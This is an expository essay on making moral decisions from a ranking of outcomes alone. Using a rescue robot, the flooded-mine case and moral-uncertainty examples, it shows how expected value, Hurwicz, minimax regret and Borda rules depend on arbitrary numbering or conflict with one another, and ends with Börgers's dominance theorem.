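# Moral decisions from a ranking of outcomes alone: which rules give a verdict, and when they conflict

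## A choice with ranked outcomes and no probabilities

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. Its standard answer is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. This requires probabilities and numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another, and both are often missing. Many agents have neither and can only rank the outcomes. Moral choices are often like this. Most people are sure that a death is worse than a broken leg, but have no idea what number to put on the difference.

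### Actions, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson described in 1991. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

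Her *actions* are the three prescriptions. The *states* are the ways the world might be that she does not control. In the first, B is the cure and C the poison, and in the second, the reverse is true. An *outcome* is what results from an action in a state, so prescribing B leads to a cure in the first state and a death in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage used the same concepts in his 1954 theory of choice, treating an action as a function from states to outcomes. This separates an agent's beliefs, which are about the states, from her values, which are about the outcomes.

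Jackson holds that Jill ought to prescribe drug A, even though she is certain that a fully informed doctor would prescribe something else. Maximizing expected utility gives the same verdict, given suitable utilities and probabilities. The encyclopedia assigns −100 to death, 90 to relief and 100 to a cure, and makes the two states equally likely. Drug A then has an expected utility of 90, compared with zero for B and C.

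Without the numbers, this argument no longer works. Jill still knows that a cure is better than relief and relief is better than death. But that ranking is also consistent with valuing relief at −10, which would put B and C, still at zero, ahead of A. The case for A depends on a further belief about the size of the gaps between outcomes, namely that death is far worse than relief while a cure is only a little better.

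### Order and distance

A ranking is *ordinal* information, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. A numerical function u represents the ranking when u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly if x is at least as good as y. Any other numbers in the same order represent it equally well. For example, replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 1000 is an order-preserving recoding, and it changes nothing the agent knows.

*Cardinal* information is richer than a ranking. Only recodings of the form u′ = a·u + b, with a positive, preserve it. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, changes the zero and the unit, but a temperature rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

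An agent may not even have a ranking. Numbers can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes only if those preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). Completeness is open to doubt in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) raises the question of whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

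Transitivity can fail too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each of five language models 12 sets of choices between pairs of moral violations, asking which was worse. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single order matched the way the model leaned on every pair. This held in 8 sets when the model had to put at least 90% probability on the side that fitted the order. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's answers made four of the five models appear to have a clear moral hierarchy, but for most of these four it matched none of the separate sets. The researchers read each answer from the first token, before any reasoning, so models that deliberate might do better. Still, a designer who assumes that a machine has a moral ranking may be wrong.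 The rules in the sections below all assume a complete and transitive ranking.

### How rankings of lotteries produce numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following a suggestion that Frank Ramsey had made in 1926, showed in 1944 how to measure how far apart ranked outcomes are in value. Their method has the agent rank lotteries as well as plain outcomes. It assigns the worst outcome the value 0 and the best the value 1. The value of any outcome x in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.

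The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's value is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It is 3/4 if Amsterdam has the value 0 and Cardiff 1, and 4 if Amsterdam has the value 1 and Cardiff 5.

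A more complicated lottery reduces to a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes if we replace each prize with the best-or-worst lottery that the agent finds equally good. This lottery's chance of the best outcome is the sum of each prize's probability times its value, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. An agent that prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one therefore ranks lotteries by expected utility.

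Two assumptions beyond completeness and transitivity carry the construction. *Continuity* guarantees that the balancing probability p exists. *Independence* guarantees that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse the preference between them. People have challenged both. Someone who thinks that no chance of a cure, however high, could justify any risk of killing a patient rejects continuity for that choice, and then relief has no number on a scale that runs from death to cure. (The usual reply is that the same person would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.)

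Under this construction, assigning numbers to outcomes also commits an agent to judgments about gambles. On Jill's scale, relief at 90 lies 95% of the way from death to cure, so the encyclopedia's figures imply that certain relief is exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of a cure and a 5% chance of death. Hardly any doctor would accept that equivalence for a skin complaint. The figures are only illustrative, but a serious assignment would have to put relief much closer to the cure.

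Cardinal values are measured here using lotteries with stated probabilities. These need not be the probabilities of the states in the decision at hand, so an agent with no idea which state is actual could still have cardinal values if it had ranked enough lotteries with known odds. But a ranking of nine plain outcomes includes no ranking of lotteries, so it leaves open, for instance, whether the fifth-best outcome is better or worse than a coin flip between the best and the worst.

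Other ways of deriving cardinal values need more than a ranking of outcomes. An agent might directly judge that the difference in value between x and y is bigger than the difference between y and z. Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that no one could carry out.

A utility derived from lotteries also does not have to measure goodness itself. A risk-averse agent can consider one outcome twice as good as another and still give it less than twice the utility.

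### Four levels of knowledge

An agent can also know more or less about the states. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) sorts decision-making models by how much information they require.

| Level | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic uncertainty | The possible states, with a probability for each |
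| Plausibility order | The possible states, ordered from more to less plausible |
| Strict uncertainty | The possible states and nothing more |
| Complete ignorance | For each action, only the set of outcomes it might have |

Below, "ignorance" without a qualifier means the third level, where the agent can list the states but has no probabilities for them. The fourth level gives the agent less information than it seems to, as Ben Larbi and colleagues show with a small example. The example has four outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and two states. Action *a* leads to the best outcome in the first state and the third-best in the second. Action *b* leads to the second-best in the first state and the worst in the second. Action *a* has the better outcome in both states, so it *dominates* *b*. One action dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.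 Dominance is about as strong a reason for choosing an action as an agent without numbers can have.

If we remove the states, we know only that *a* leads to the best or the third-best outcome, and *b* to the second-best or the worst. Then *a* might turn out third-best when *b* would have turned out second-best, so the dominance argument no longer applies, although the outcomes and their ranking haven't changed. A weaker argument for *a* remains, because its best case and its worst case are both better than *b*'s. Ben Larbi and colleagues prove that, under two axioms, a rule at this level can use only those extremes.

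An agent can end up at the fourth level simply because it cannot think of the relevant states. Any list of relevant states is also somewhat arbitrary.

### Why AI researchers wanted rules without numbers

In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers took up these poorer levels under the name of qualitative decision theory, for practical reasons. Eliciting a utility for every outcome and a probability for every state takes long questioning and repeated correction, and the people who answer often have no such numbers to give. A user can say at once that a robot should scratch the floor rather than frighten a child, but not how much better that is. Some decisions come up only once, so there are no frequencies to consult and no long run over which gains and losses even out. A robot that observes only part of its surroundings will also meet situations its designers never foresaw, for which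 nobody has supplied numbers.

Developers still have little cardinal information when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Whitfill (2025) proves in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm relying on such comparisons alone can systematically recover the model that people would most prefer.

### The rescue robot

Suppose a rescue robot has reached a collapsed building and lost contact with its operators. It can prop up the entrance and wait for a human crew (action A), cut through the east wall (B), or cut through the west wall (C). The outcome depends on where the survivors are and which walls carry weight. The robot's sensors have narrowed these possibilities to three states, s1, s2 and s3, but it has no probabilities for them. Its designers have ranked the nine possible outcomes from 1, in which everyone inside dies, to 9, in which everyone gets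 out unharmed. The outcomes in between mix deaths, lasting injuries and danger to the crew, and the designers could not measure how much better one outcome is than another.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: prop up the entrance and wait | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **B**: cut through the east wall | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| **C**: cut through the west wall | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The entries rank the outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another. Going from 1 to 2 might reduce the number of deaths from forty to thirty-nine, and going from 2 to 3 might reduce it from thirty-nine to none.

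No action dominates another. B is better than A in s1 and s3 but worse in s2. C is better than both A and B in s2 and s3 but worse than both in s1. A is not the best action in any state, but that doesn't rule it out, since the drug that Jill ought to prescribe isn't the best in any state either.

### Three ways to lack a verdict

The claim that the robot's information leaves the choice indeterminate could refer to three different problems, and each needs a different remedy.

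The first is *silence*, where a rule gives no verdict at all. Dominance gives no verdict on any pair of actions in the table. Silence is different from a tie. If A and B were equally good, any improvement to A would make it better than B. But if A's outcome in s3 is replaced with a slightly better one that still ranks below B's, dominance still gives no verdict between them. To get past silence, an agent needs more information, a further rule, or a willingness to count several actions as acceptable.

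Another problem is *dependence on arbitrary numbers*. A rule may give a verdict that can be reversed by renumbering the outcomes without changing their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple case. One option leads with equal chances to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first option. But if the numbers express only an order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second option's average to 5 and reverse the verdict. This problem is easier to miss than the lack of a verdict, because the arithmetic always produces an answer and nothing in the answer shows that it depends on the numbering.

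The last trouble is *conflict*. Two rules may each use only the ranking, give a definite verdict that survives any recoding, and still select different actions. Someone who wants above all to avoid disaster and someone who wants the best possible rescue can both read the table correctly and disagree about which wall to send the robot to, or whether to send it at all. To settle the disagreement, they need a reason to prefer one rule to the other, which the table does not contain. The sections below test each rule for all three troubles, using the robot's choice as the common example.

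## Rules whose verdict changes with the numbers given to the ranks

Philosophers often use the case of a flooded mine to discuss decisions under uncertainty. Ten miners are stuck in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten live. If they block the other one, all the water runs to the miners and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway, and only the miner lowest down dies.

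Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take the case from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan's 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*. They find it obvious that the rescuers should block neither shaft and expect most moral theories to imply this, though a few extreme ones might not. Like Jill when she prescribes drug A, the rescuers would knowingly choose an action that is not the best one available.

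Blocking neither shaft saves more lives in expectation if the miners are equally likely to be in either one, as the philosopher Michael Shaffer specifies in his version of the case. It saves nine lives for certain, while blocking one shaft has equal chances of saving ten or none, for an expected five.

A variant constructed here for comparison changes the number of miners who survive if the rescuers block neither shaft. The water now rises almost to the top of both shafts, and only the miner highest up survives.

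| Action | Saved if the miners are in the first shaft | Saved if they are in the second | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the first shaft | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block the second shaft | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither (original case) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Block neither (variant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking of outcomes is the same in both versions, with saving everyone best, saving some second, and saving no one worst. Yet blocking neither shaft saves more lives in expectation in the original case, while gambling on one shaft saves more in the variant. The two actions break even when the middle outcome saves five miners, and an agent that knows only the ranking cannot tell whether it saves more or fewer than that. A rule that uses only the ranking must treat both cases alike, so if it prefers either action, it will favor the one that saves fewer lives in expectation in one of the cases.

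Adding probabilities to the ranking isn't enough to solve this. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a driver who comes to a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, in which case it would be best to speed through, but the driver still ought not to. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, the answer would be different, even with the same ranking and probabilities. They quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard's explanation that what would be best given all the facts yields only a ranking, while what someone ought to do without knowing all the facts also depends on cardinal utilities.

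### Treating the states as equally likely

The robot outside the collapsed building has neither probabilities nor cardinal values, but its designers could assume both. They could treat the three states as equally likely, on the ground that nothing makes one likelier than another, and use the ranks from 1 to 9 as the values of the outcomes. Because the states are treated as equally likely, the robot would then maximise expected value by choosing the action with the highest total value.

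Using the ranks as values assumes that neighbouring outcomes always differ equally in value. In the *recoding test*, we replace the ranks with other numbers in the same order and apply the rule again to see whether it selects a different action. Two recodings are enough here, one with a wide gap near the bottom of the ranking and one with a wide gap near the top.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
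|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Low gap | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| High gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 100 | 101 | 102 |

With the ranks as values, A, B and C total 12, 17 and 16, so the robot cuts through the east wall (B). With the low gap, the totals are 33, 30 and 29, and the robot waits (A) because only waiting avoids the two worst outcomes. With the high gap, the totals are 12, 110 and 202, and the robot cuts through the west wall (C), the only action with two outcomes above the gap. A designer could therefore make the robot take any of the three actions by choosing the numbers, while still ranking every outcome correctly.

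An outcome's rank depends on how many other outcomes the designers happened to list, so the ranks are not clearly a more natural choice than the other numbers. Suppose the designers had ranked seventeen outcomes, with eight extra ones between outcomes 2 and 3, and none of the robot's three actions could bring them about. Counting from 0, the nine outcomes in the table would then have the ranks 0, 1 and 10 to 16, which are the low-gap numbers.

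The equal probabilities also depend on how the states are listed. Suppose s2 covers two possibilities, with and without a gas pipe behind the plaster, and the pipe makes no difference to any outcome. If the designers list these as separate states, each of the four states gets a probability of 1/4, and the totals of the ranks become 16 for A, 19 for B and 23 for C. The robot now goes through the west wall, although nobody has learned anything about where the survivors are.

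### Weighing the best and worst outcomes

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a rule in 1951 for situations in which the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. The agent picks a weight α between 0 and 1, and scores each action by

α × (value of its best outcome) + (1 − α) × (value of its worst outcome).

The rule then takes the action with the highest score. A larger α means more optimism. The rule becomes maximin at α = 0 and maximax at α = 1. No order-preserving recoding changes the verdict of either.

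In between, recoding does matter. With α = 1/2 and the ranks as values, A scores 4, B scores 5.5 and C scores 4.5, so B wins. With the low gap the scores are 11, 8.5 and 7.5, and A wins. Write u(3) for the number given to outcome 3, and so on. A then scores higher than B exactly when

(1 − α) × [u(3) − u(2)] > α × [u(9) − u(5)].

With the ranks, A comes out ahead of B only if α is below 1/5. With the low gap, A comes out ahead for any α below 9/13, or about 0.69. A designer who had carefully settled on α = 0.4 as the right level of caution would still not know which action the robot should take. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, one can get either verdict by widening one of the two gaps far enough.

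The rule never selects C, because B's best outcome is 9 and C's is 8, while B's worst outcome is 2 and C's is 1. B therefore scores higher for every weight and every numbering, even though C is better than B in two of the three states. The score does not depend on an action's middle outcome, so having two good outcomes instead of one does not raise C's score.

Hurwicz wanted this feature. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post, reports that he was less interested in the weighted average than in the wider class of rules that look only at the best and worst cases. He derived that class from a few conditions that seem weak. One is that if an agent's options don't distinguish between two states, it should not matter whether the agent lists them separately or as one. Equal probabilities fail that condition, as the gas pipe shows. The post favors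 Hurwicz's approach but concludes that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive. It also notes that Hurwicz relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern for the assumption that numbers can measure utility. He was writing for agents who lack probabilities but have cardinal values, so the robot falls outside the cases he had in mind.

### Minimising regret

Savage's *minimax regret* rule picks the action whose largest regret across all states is smallest. An action's regret in a state is the value of the best outcome available in that state minus the value of the action's own outcome.

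With the ranks as values, the best available outcomes are 9 in s1, 7 in s2 and 8 in s3. Waiting (A) has regrets of 6, 3 and 3, the east wall (B) has 0, 5 and 2, and the west wall (C) has 8, 0 and 0. The largest regrets are 6, 5 and 8, so B wins with the smallest. With the low gap, B's regret in s2 rises to 13, while A's is never more than 6, so A wins.

| Numbers used | Total (A, B, C) | Hurwicz score, α = 1/2 (A, B, C) | Largest regret (A, B, C) |
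|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 12, 17, 16: B wins | 4, 5.5, 4.5: B wins | 6, 5, 8: B wins |
| Low gap | 33, 30, 29: A wins | 11, 8.5, 7.5: A wins | 6, 13, 16: A wins |
| High gap | 12, 110, 202: C wins | 4, 52, 51: B wins | 99, 98, 101: B wins |

Minimax regret selects A when the gap between outcomes 2 and 3 is wider than the gap between outcomes 7 and 9, and B when it is narrower. The ranking does not specify which gap is wider. Minimax regret cannot select C either, because if the robot chooses C and the state is s1, it gets the worst of the nine outcomes when it could have had the best, and no other regret in the table can be as large.

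On some tables, such as the flooded mine, minimax regret gives the same verdict whatever numbers the ranks are given. If the rescuers block neither shaft, their regret is the gap between saving everyone and saving some. If they block the wrong shaft, it is the gap between saving everyone and saving no one, which is always larger. Under minimax regret they should therefore block neither shaft in both versions, though this may not be sensible when it saves only one miner out of ten.

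The rule's choice between two actions can also depend on whether a third action, which it rejects, is available. If the robot's nine outcomes have the values 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the largest regrets are 6 for A, 8 for B and 11 for C, so the rule selects A. If falling rubble then blocks the west wall, C is no longer possible. B's largest regret drops to 5 while A's stays at 6, so the rule now selects B.

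Measuring regret also requires comparing the outcome with what other acts would have produced in the actual state, but the agent may never learn which state that was. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* extends the rule to such agents, for example those who observe only the outcome when several states could have produced it.

This problem arises only when someone does arithmetic with numbers that record just an order. If the numbers are cardinal, changing the zero point or the unit never changes which action has the highest total, the highest Hurwicz score or the smallest maximum regret.

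### Scoring by rank on purpose

Someone could accept all this and still score by rank, using the scores to settle a disagreement fairly rather than to measure value. Elections can work this way. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each candidate points according to how many rivals each voter ranks below them.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply Borda's method to people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. They usually advise such a person to maximise expected value across the theories, using her *credence* in each theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true) as its probability. But this requires every theory to supply cardinal values on a common scale, and they suggest that Kant's ethics supplies only a ranking. On his view murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but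 they doubt it makes sense to ask which gap is larger.

If a theory only ranks the options, the numbers made up for its ranks can determine the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The left room has an even chance of containing four people, and the right room has one person lying in plain view. A utilitarian theory assigns −1 to the left room and −2 to the right. A deontological theory, which treats saving someone in evident danger as an absolute duty, assigns them −10,000 and −1,000, using large numbers to represent the force of the duty. The robot has 99% credence in the utilitarian theory and 1% in the deontological one. The weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, as the deontological theory recommends.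 If its designers had instead used −2 and −1 for the deontological theory, which rank the rooms in the same order, the sums would have been −1.01 and −1.99, and the robot would have gone left.

Szabo and colleagues assume that the large numbers are meaningful, and object that a theory with so little credence should not dominate. If the theory only ranks the rooms, the numbers are also arbitrary.

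The *Borda rule* avoids them. An option's score under a theory is the number of options that the theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds the results, and takes the option with the highest sum. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says he turned to voting methods because, if theories only order the options, a method has only the orderings and the credences to work with.

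MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with a judge, Julia, who is confident that the defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. A retrial would postpone the acquittal and make a riot much less likely. She divides her credence among three theories.

| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
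| Common-sense | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontological | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

If Julia followed the theory she finds most credible, she would convict an innocent man, although she has 65% credence that this is the worst option. Every theory she considers ranks the retrial first or second. The retrial scores 0.68 under the Borda rule, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

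### Why Borda and not another voting method

Many voting methods would select the retrial. It wins both of its head-to-head comparisons, beating conviction with 65% of Julia's credence and acquittal with 69%. *Condorcet* methods, the ones voting theorists admire most, always elect an option that wins every such comparison, if there is one.

MacAskill and colleagues reject Condorcet methods because, under every one of them, raising one's credence in a theory can make the verdict worse by that theory's own ranking. In their example, a military commander, Jane, has four options for getting aid through enemy territory and divides her credence among five theories. One well-known Condorcet method picks the option whose largest head-to-head defeat is smallest, which at first is arming her soldiers more heavily. New arguments then raise her credence in the strictest theory from 1/16 to 1/4, and the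 method switches to bombing an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks lower than arming the soldiers. Under the Borda rule, the same change moves the verdict from bombing a hospital, which the strictest theory ranks last, to arming the soldiers, which it ranks second.

Among the plausible methods that voting theorists commonly discuss, only those that award points by position meet the requirement. MacAskill and colleagues single out Borda's points by adding a condition called *Cancellation*, under which all the options tie if, for every pair, the person thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one.

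Cancellation is easier to doubt. Suppose someone is split evenly between two theories, one ranking three options X, Y, Z and the other ranking them Z, Y, X. Cancellation makes all three equally good choices, yet Y looks like a safe compromise. They reply that preferring Y would be the ordinal counterpart of risk aversion, and that since they favour risk neutrality for cardinal values, they should favour it here too.

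They would use the rule only when the theories provide nothing more than a ranking. Suppose X, Y and Z have the values 10, 9 and 0 on one theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. Y is then nearly the best option on both, and counting ranks would discard that information. For theories with cardinal values but no common scale, they propose *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, then adds them up.

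### Ranks and scales in machine ethics

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) applies these ideas to programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It mentions Borda scores as a way to turn a ranking into numbers, but all of its experiments start from theories that already have cardinal values.

The scale of the numbers can change the verdict even when the ranking stays the same. In an experiment by Ecoffet and Lehman, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory gives −1 for each person harmed. The deontological theory gives −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing. Changing the deontological −1 to −10 represents the same preferences, but it strongly affected what the agent did. Suppose five people are on the track and the agent gives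 the two theories equal credence. With −1, diverting the trolley has an expected value of −1 and doing nothing has −2.5, so the agent diverts it. With −10, diverting has −5.5, so the agent does nothing. Variance voting gave the same result on both scales.

Variance voting had a different weakness, which Ecoffet and Lehman showed by adding a "doomsday" button that would harm a great many people and that both theories rank last. The agent never pressed it, but in many situations where it had previously diverted the trolley, it now did nothing. The button stretches the range of the utilitarian values much more than that of the deontological ones, so equalising the variances shrinks the utilitarian advantage of diverting the trolley. By their figures, in a one-off choice with five people on the track, the agent needs just over 50% credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley without the button,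 and about 89% with it. The button would not have changed the Borda rule's verdict. Both theories rank it below the other two options, so it adds one point to each of their scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained one language model on examples of utilitarian judgments, one on deontological judgments and one on judgments about virtue. Their method converts the output of any theory that only ranks actions, typically deontology, into Borda scores. It then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation and adds the results across theories, giving all three equal credence. The combined system agreed with common-sense moral labels 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models.

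Three philosophy PhD students also compared its answers on 16 pairs of actions with their own judgments. It did about as well as an earlier system, Delphi, with 14 acceptable answers to Delphi's 13. But we can learn little about Borda scores from this result, because when there are only two options, dividing by the standard deviation gives every theory the same margin between them, whatever numbers it started with. With equal credences, the procedure is then a majority vote among three models.

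*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations from different situations violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another if all the separate rankings do. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which merging groups reverses a pattern that holds in each of them.

### States as voters

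The robot is uncertain about the building, not about moral theories, but the same method applies if each state counts as a voter. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, does this for a single decision-maker who has only ordinal information about her future preferences, and names moral uncertainty as one application.

There are no ties in the robot's table, so it is enough to count how many rival actions each action beats in each state.

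| | s1 | s2 | s3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **B**: east wall | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **C**: west wall | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

C wins, and no recoding can change that, because the Borda rule uses only the order of the outcomes. Yet B won when the ranks of the same outcomes were added up. The results differ because adding up the ranks compares each outcome with all nine in the table, so having the worst of them in s1 counts heavily against C. The Borda rule compares an outcome only with those of the other alternatives in the same state, so in s1 C loses exactly as many points for killing everyone inside as it would for an outcome slightly worse than A's.

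Ignoring comparisons between states makes sense when the voters are moral theories, because there may be no way to tell whether one theory's worst option is worse than another's. The robot has those comparisons, since its designers ranked all nine outcomes on a single list. The Borda rule therefore discards some of the little information the robot has. The rule also gives each state one vote, so its verdict can depend on how the states are divided, as it can when states are given equal probabilities. If the designers split s1 into two states with the same outcomes, B gets 5 points and C gets 4.

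### Options that nobody would choose

A more serious objection is that adding dominated actions to the list can change the verdict. Suppose the robot can also cut through the east wall with a worn blade, which in every state leads to an outcome just below B's, or with a very worn blade, which leads to one just below that. B dominates both of these actions, so the robot has no reason to consider them. But with five actions on the list, B gets 4 points in s1, 2 in s2 and 3 in s3, a total of 9. C gets 0, 4 and 4, a total of 8. The robot therefore switches from the west wall to the east wall.

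An extra action changes the point difference between B and C only in states where it ranks between them. In s1 both worn blades rank below B and above C, which adds two points to B's lead. In s2 and s3 they rank below both B and C.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same problem in a hiring decision. A manager is choosing between a single mother who has no other prospect of work, a well-qualified graduate, and a young man from a poor background. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them in that order, 30% in one that ranks the graduate first, the young man second and the mother last, and 40% in one that ranks the young man first, the mother second and the graduate last. The Borda rule selects the young man. If the mother withdraws, the rule selects the graduate instead, because the manager has 60% credence in theories that rank the graduate above the young man.

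They are unsure how serious these reversals are. One worry is that a trader could exploit them by leading the agent through a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. They point to recent work arguing that agents with cyclical preferences are not vulnerable to this. Another worry is that voters could exploit the rule by lying about their preferences, which makes Borda's method risky in real elections. This risk doesn't arise with moral theories, because they cannot misreport anything, and an agent who misreported her own theories would deceive only herself. An agent could avoid the reversals by scoring each option against every conceivable option instead of only the available ones, but they reject this because nobody could work out the scores.

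Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda rule and several similar methods sometimes prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory to which the agent gives any credence. For example, suppose an agent divides her credence equally among three theories and faces three yes-or-no decisions. In each decision, two theories favour yes by 1 unit and the third favours no by 3 units, and the theory that favours no is different each time. With only two options, the Borda rule follows the majority, so she says yes all three times. According to each theory, she gains 2 units and loses 3, so saying no all three times would have been better.

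MacAskill and colleagues deal more directly with options that differ only trivially, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right. They give every option a size, or *measure*, and score each option by the total size of the options above and below it instead of their number. Dividing an option in two splits its size between the parts, so the scores don't change.

This works for exact duplicates, but the worn blades are slightly worse than B. If each of the robot's three original actions has a size of 1/3, C scores 2/3, B scores 0 and A scores −2/3. If the east wall's share is then divided equally among the good blade and the two worn ones, each has 1/9. B now gains 2/9 in every state for beating the worn blades, which adds up to 2/3 and ties it with C. C wins if the good blade keeps more than a third of the east wall's share, and B wins if it keeps less. The ranking doesn't determine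 how large the good blade's share should be.

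## What the ranking alone can rule out

A designer can make the rescue robot take any of its three actions without misstating the ranking, by choosing the probabilities and the values of the outcomes. One response is to consider all possible probabilities and all values that fit the ranking, instead of looking for the right ones. Some actions may not be best under any combination of these, and an agent that knows only the ranking can reject them.

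### Strict and weak dominance

In game theory, one action *strictly* dominates another if it is better in every state. *Weak* dominance, the kind used so far, allows ties in some states but not in all.

A strictly dominated action never maximises expected utility, whatever the probabilities of the states, because another action has a better outcome in every state. Weak dominance is less clear-cut. Suppose a patient has one of two infections and the doctor can't tell which. The pair (x, y) stands for an action whose outcome has rank x if the patient has the first infection and rank y if the patient has the second.

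In one version of the case, one drug cures only the first infection and another cures only the second. If staying ill has rank 1 and a cure has rank 2, the drugs' outcomes rank (2, 1) and (1, 2), and those of doing nothing rank (1, 1). Each drug weakly but not strictly dominates doing nothing. Still, no probabilities could justify doing nothing, because at least one infection has a nonzero probability, and the drug that cures it has a higher expected utility than doing nothing.

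In another version, no drug works on the second infection, and the doctor has one drug that cures the first and another that only relieves it. If illness ranks 1, relief 2 and cure 3, the drugs' outcomes for the two infections are (3, 1) and (2, 1), so the drug that cures weakly dominates the one that relieves. But if the doctor were certain that the patient had the second infection, both drugs would have the same expected utility, so the weaker one would also maximise it.

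### Börgers's theorem

In *Pure Strategy Dominance* (1993), the economist Tilman Börgers found the condition that separates these cases. He considered weak dominance on every non-empty set of states the agent might take seriously, including the full set. He proved that an action maximises expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities that respect the ranking unless, on every such set, some other action weakly dominates it. The dominating action can differ from set to set.

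| Action | Alternatives | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing (1, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | No: on every set of states, one of the drugs weakly dominates it |
| The weaker drug (2, 1) | (3, 1) | Yes: the drugs tie if only the second state is possible |
| Jill's drug A (2, 2) | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | Yes: neither alternative dominates it on both states together |

The last row is Jill's choice, with death ranked 1, relief 2 and a cure 3. Drug B is better than A in one state and drug C is better in the other, so A fails on each state alone. A still passes because it needs only one set of states on which no other option dominates it.

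*Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) sets out how the three conditions are related. Every strictly dominated action fails Börgers's test, and every action that fails the test is weakly dominated. Neither converse holds, because doing nothing fails the test but is not strictly dominated, and the weaker drug is weakly dominated but passes the test.

### Why the theorem holds

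An action that fails the test never has the highest expected utility, for any probabilities and any utilities that respect the ranking. Some other action weakly dominates it on the states with positive probability. That other action is at least as good in each of those states and better in at least one, so its expected utility is higher.

For the other direction, suppose an action *a* passes, so there is a set of n states on which nothing weakly dominates it. We need probabilities and utilities that make *a* best. Guarino finds them by induction, as part of a more general result about choices made in several steps. For a single choice, we can write them down directly.

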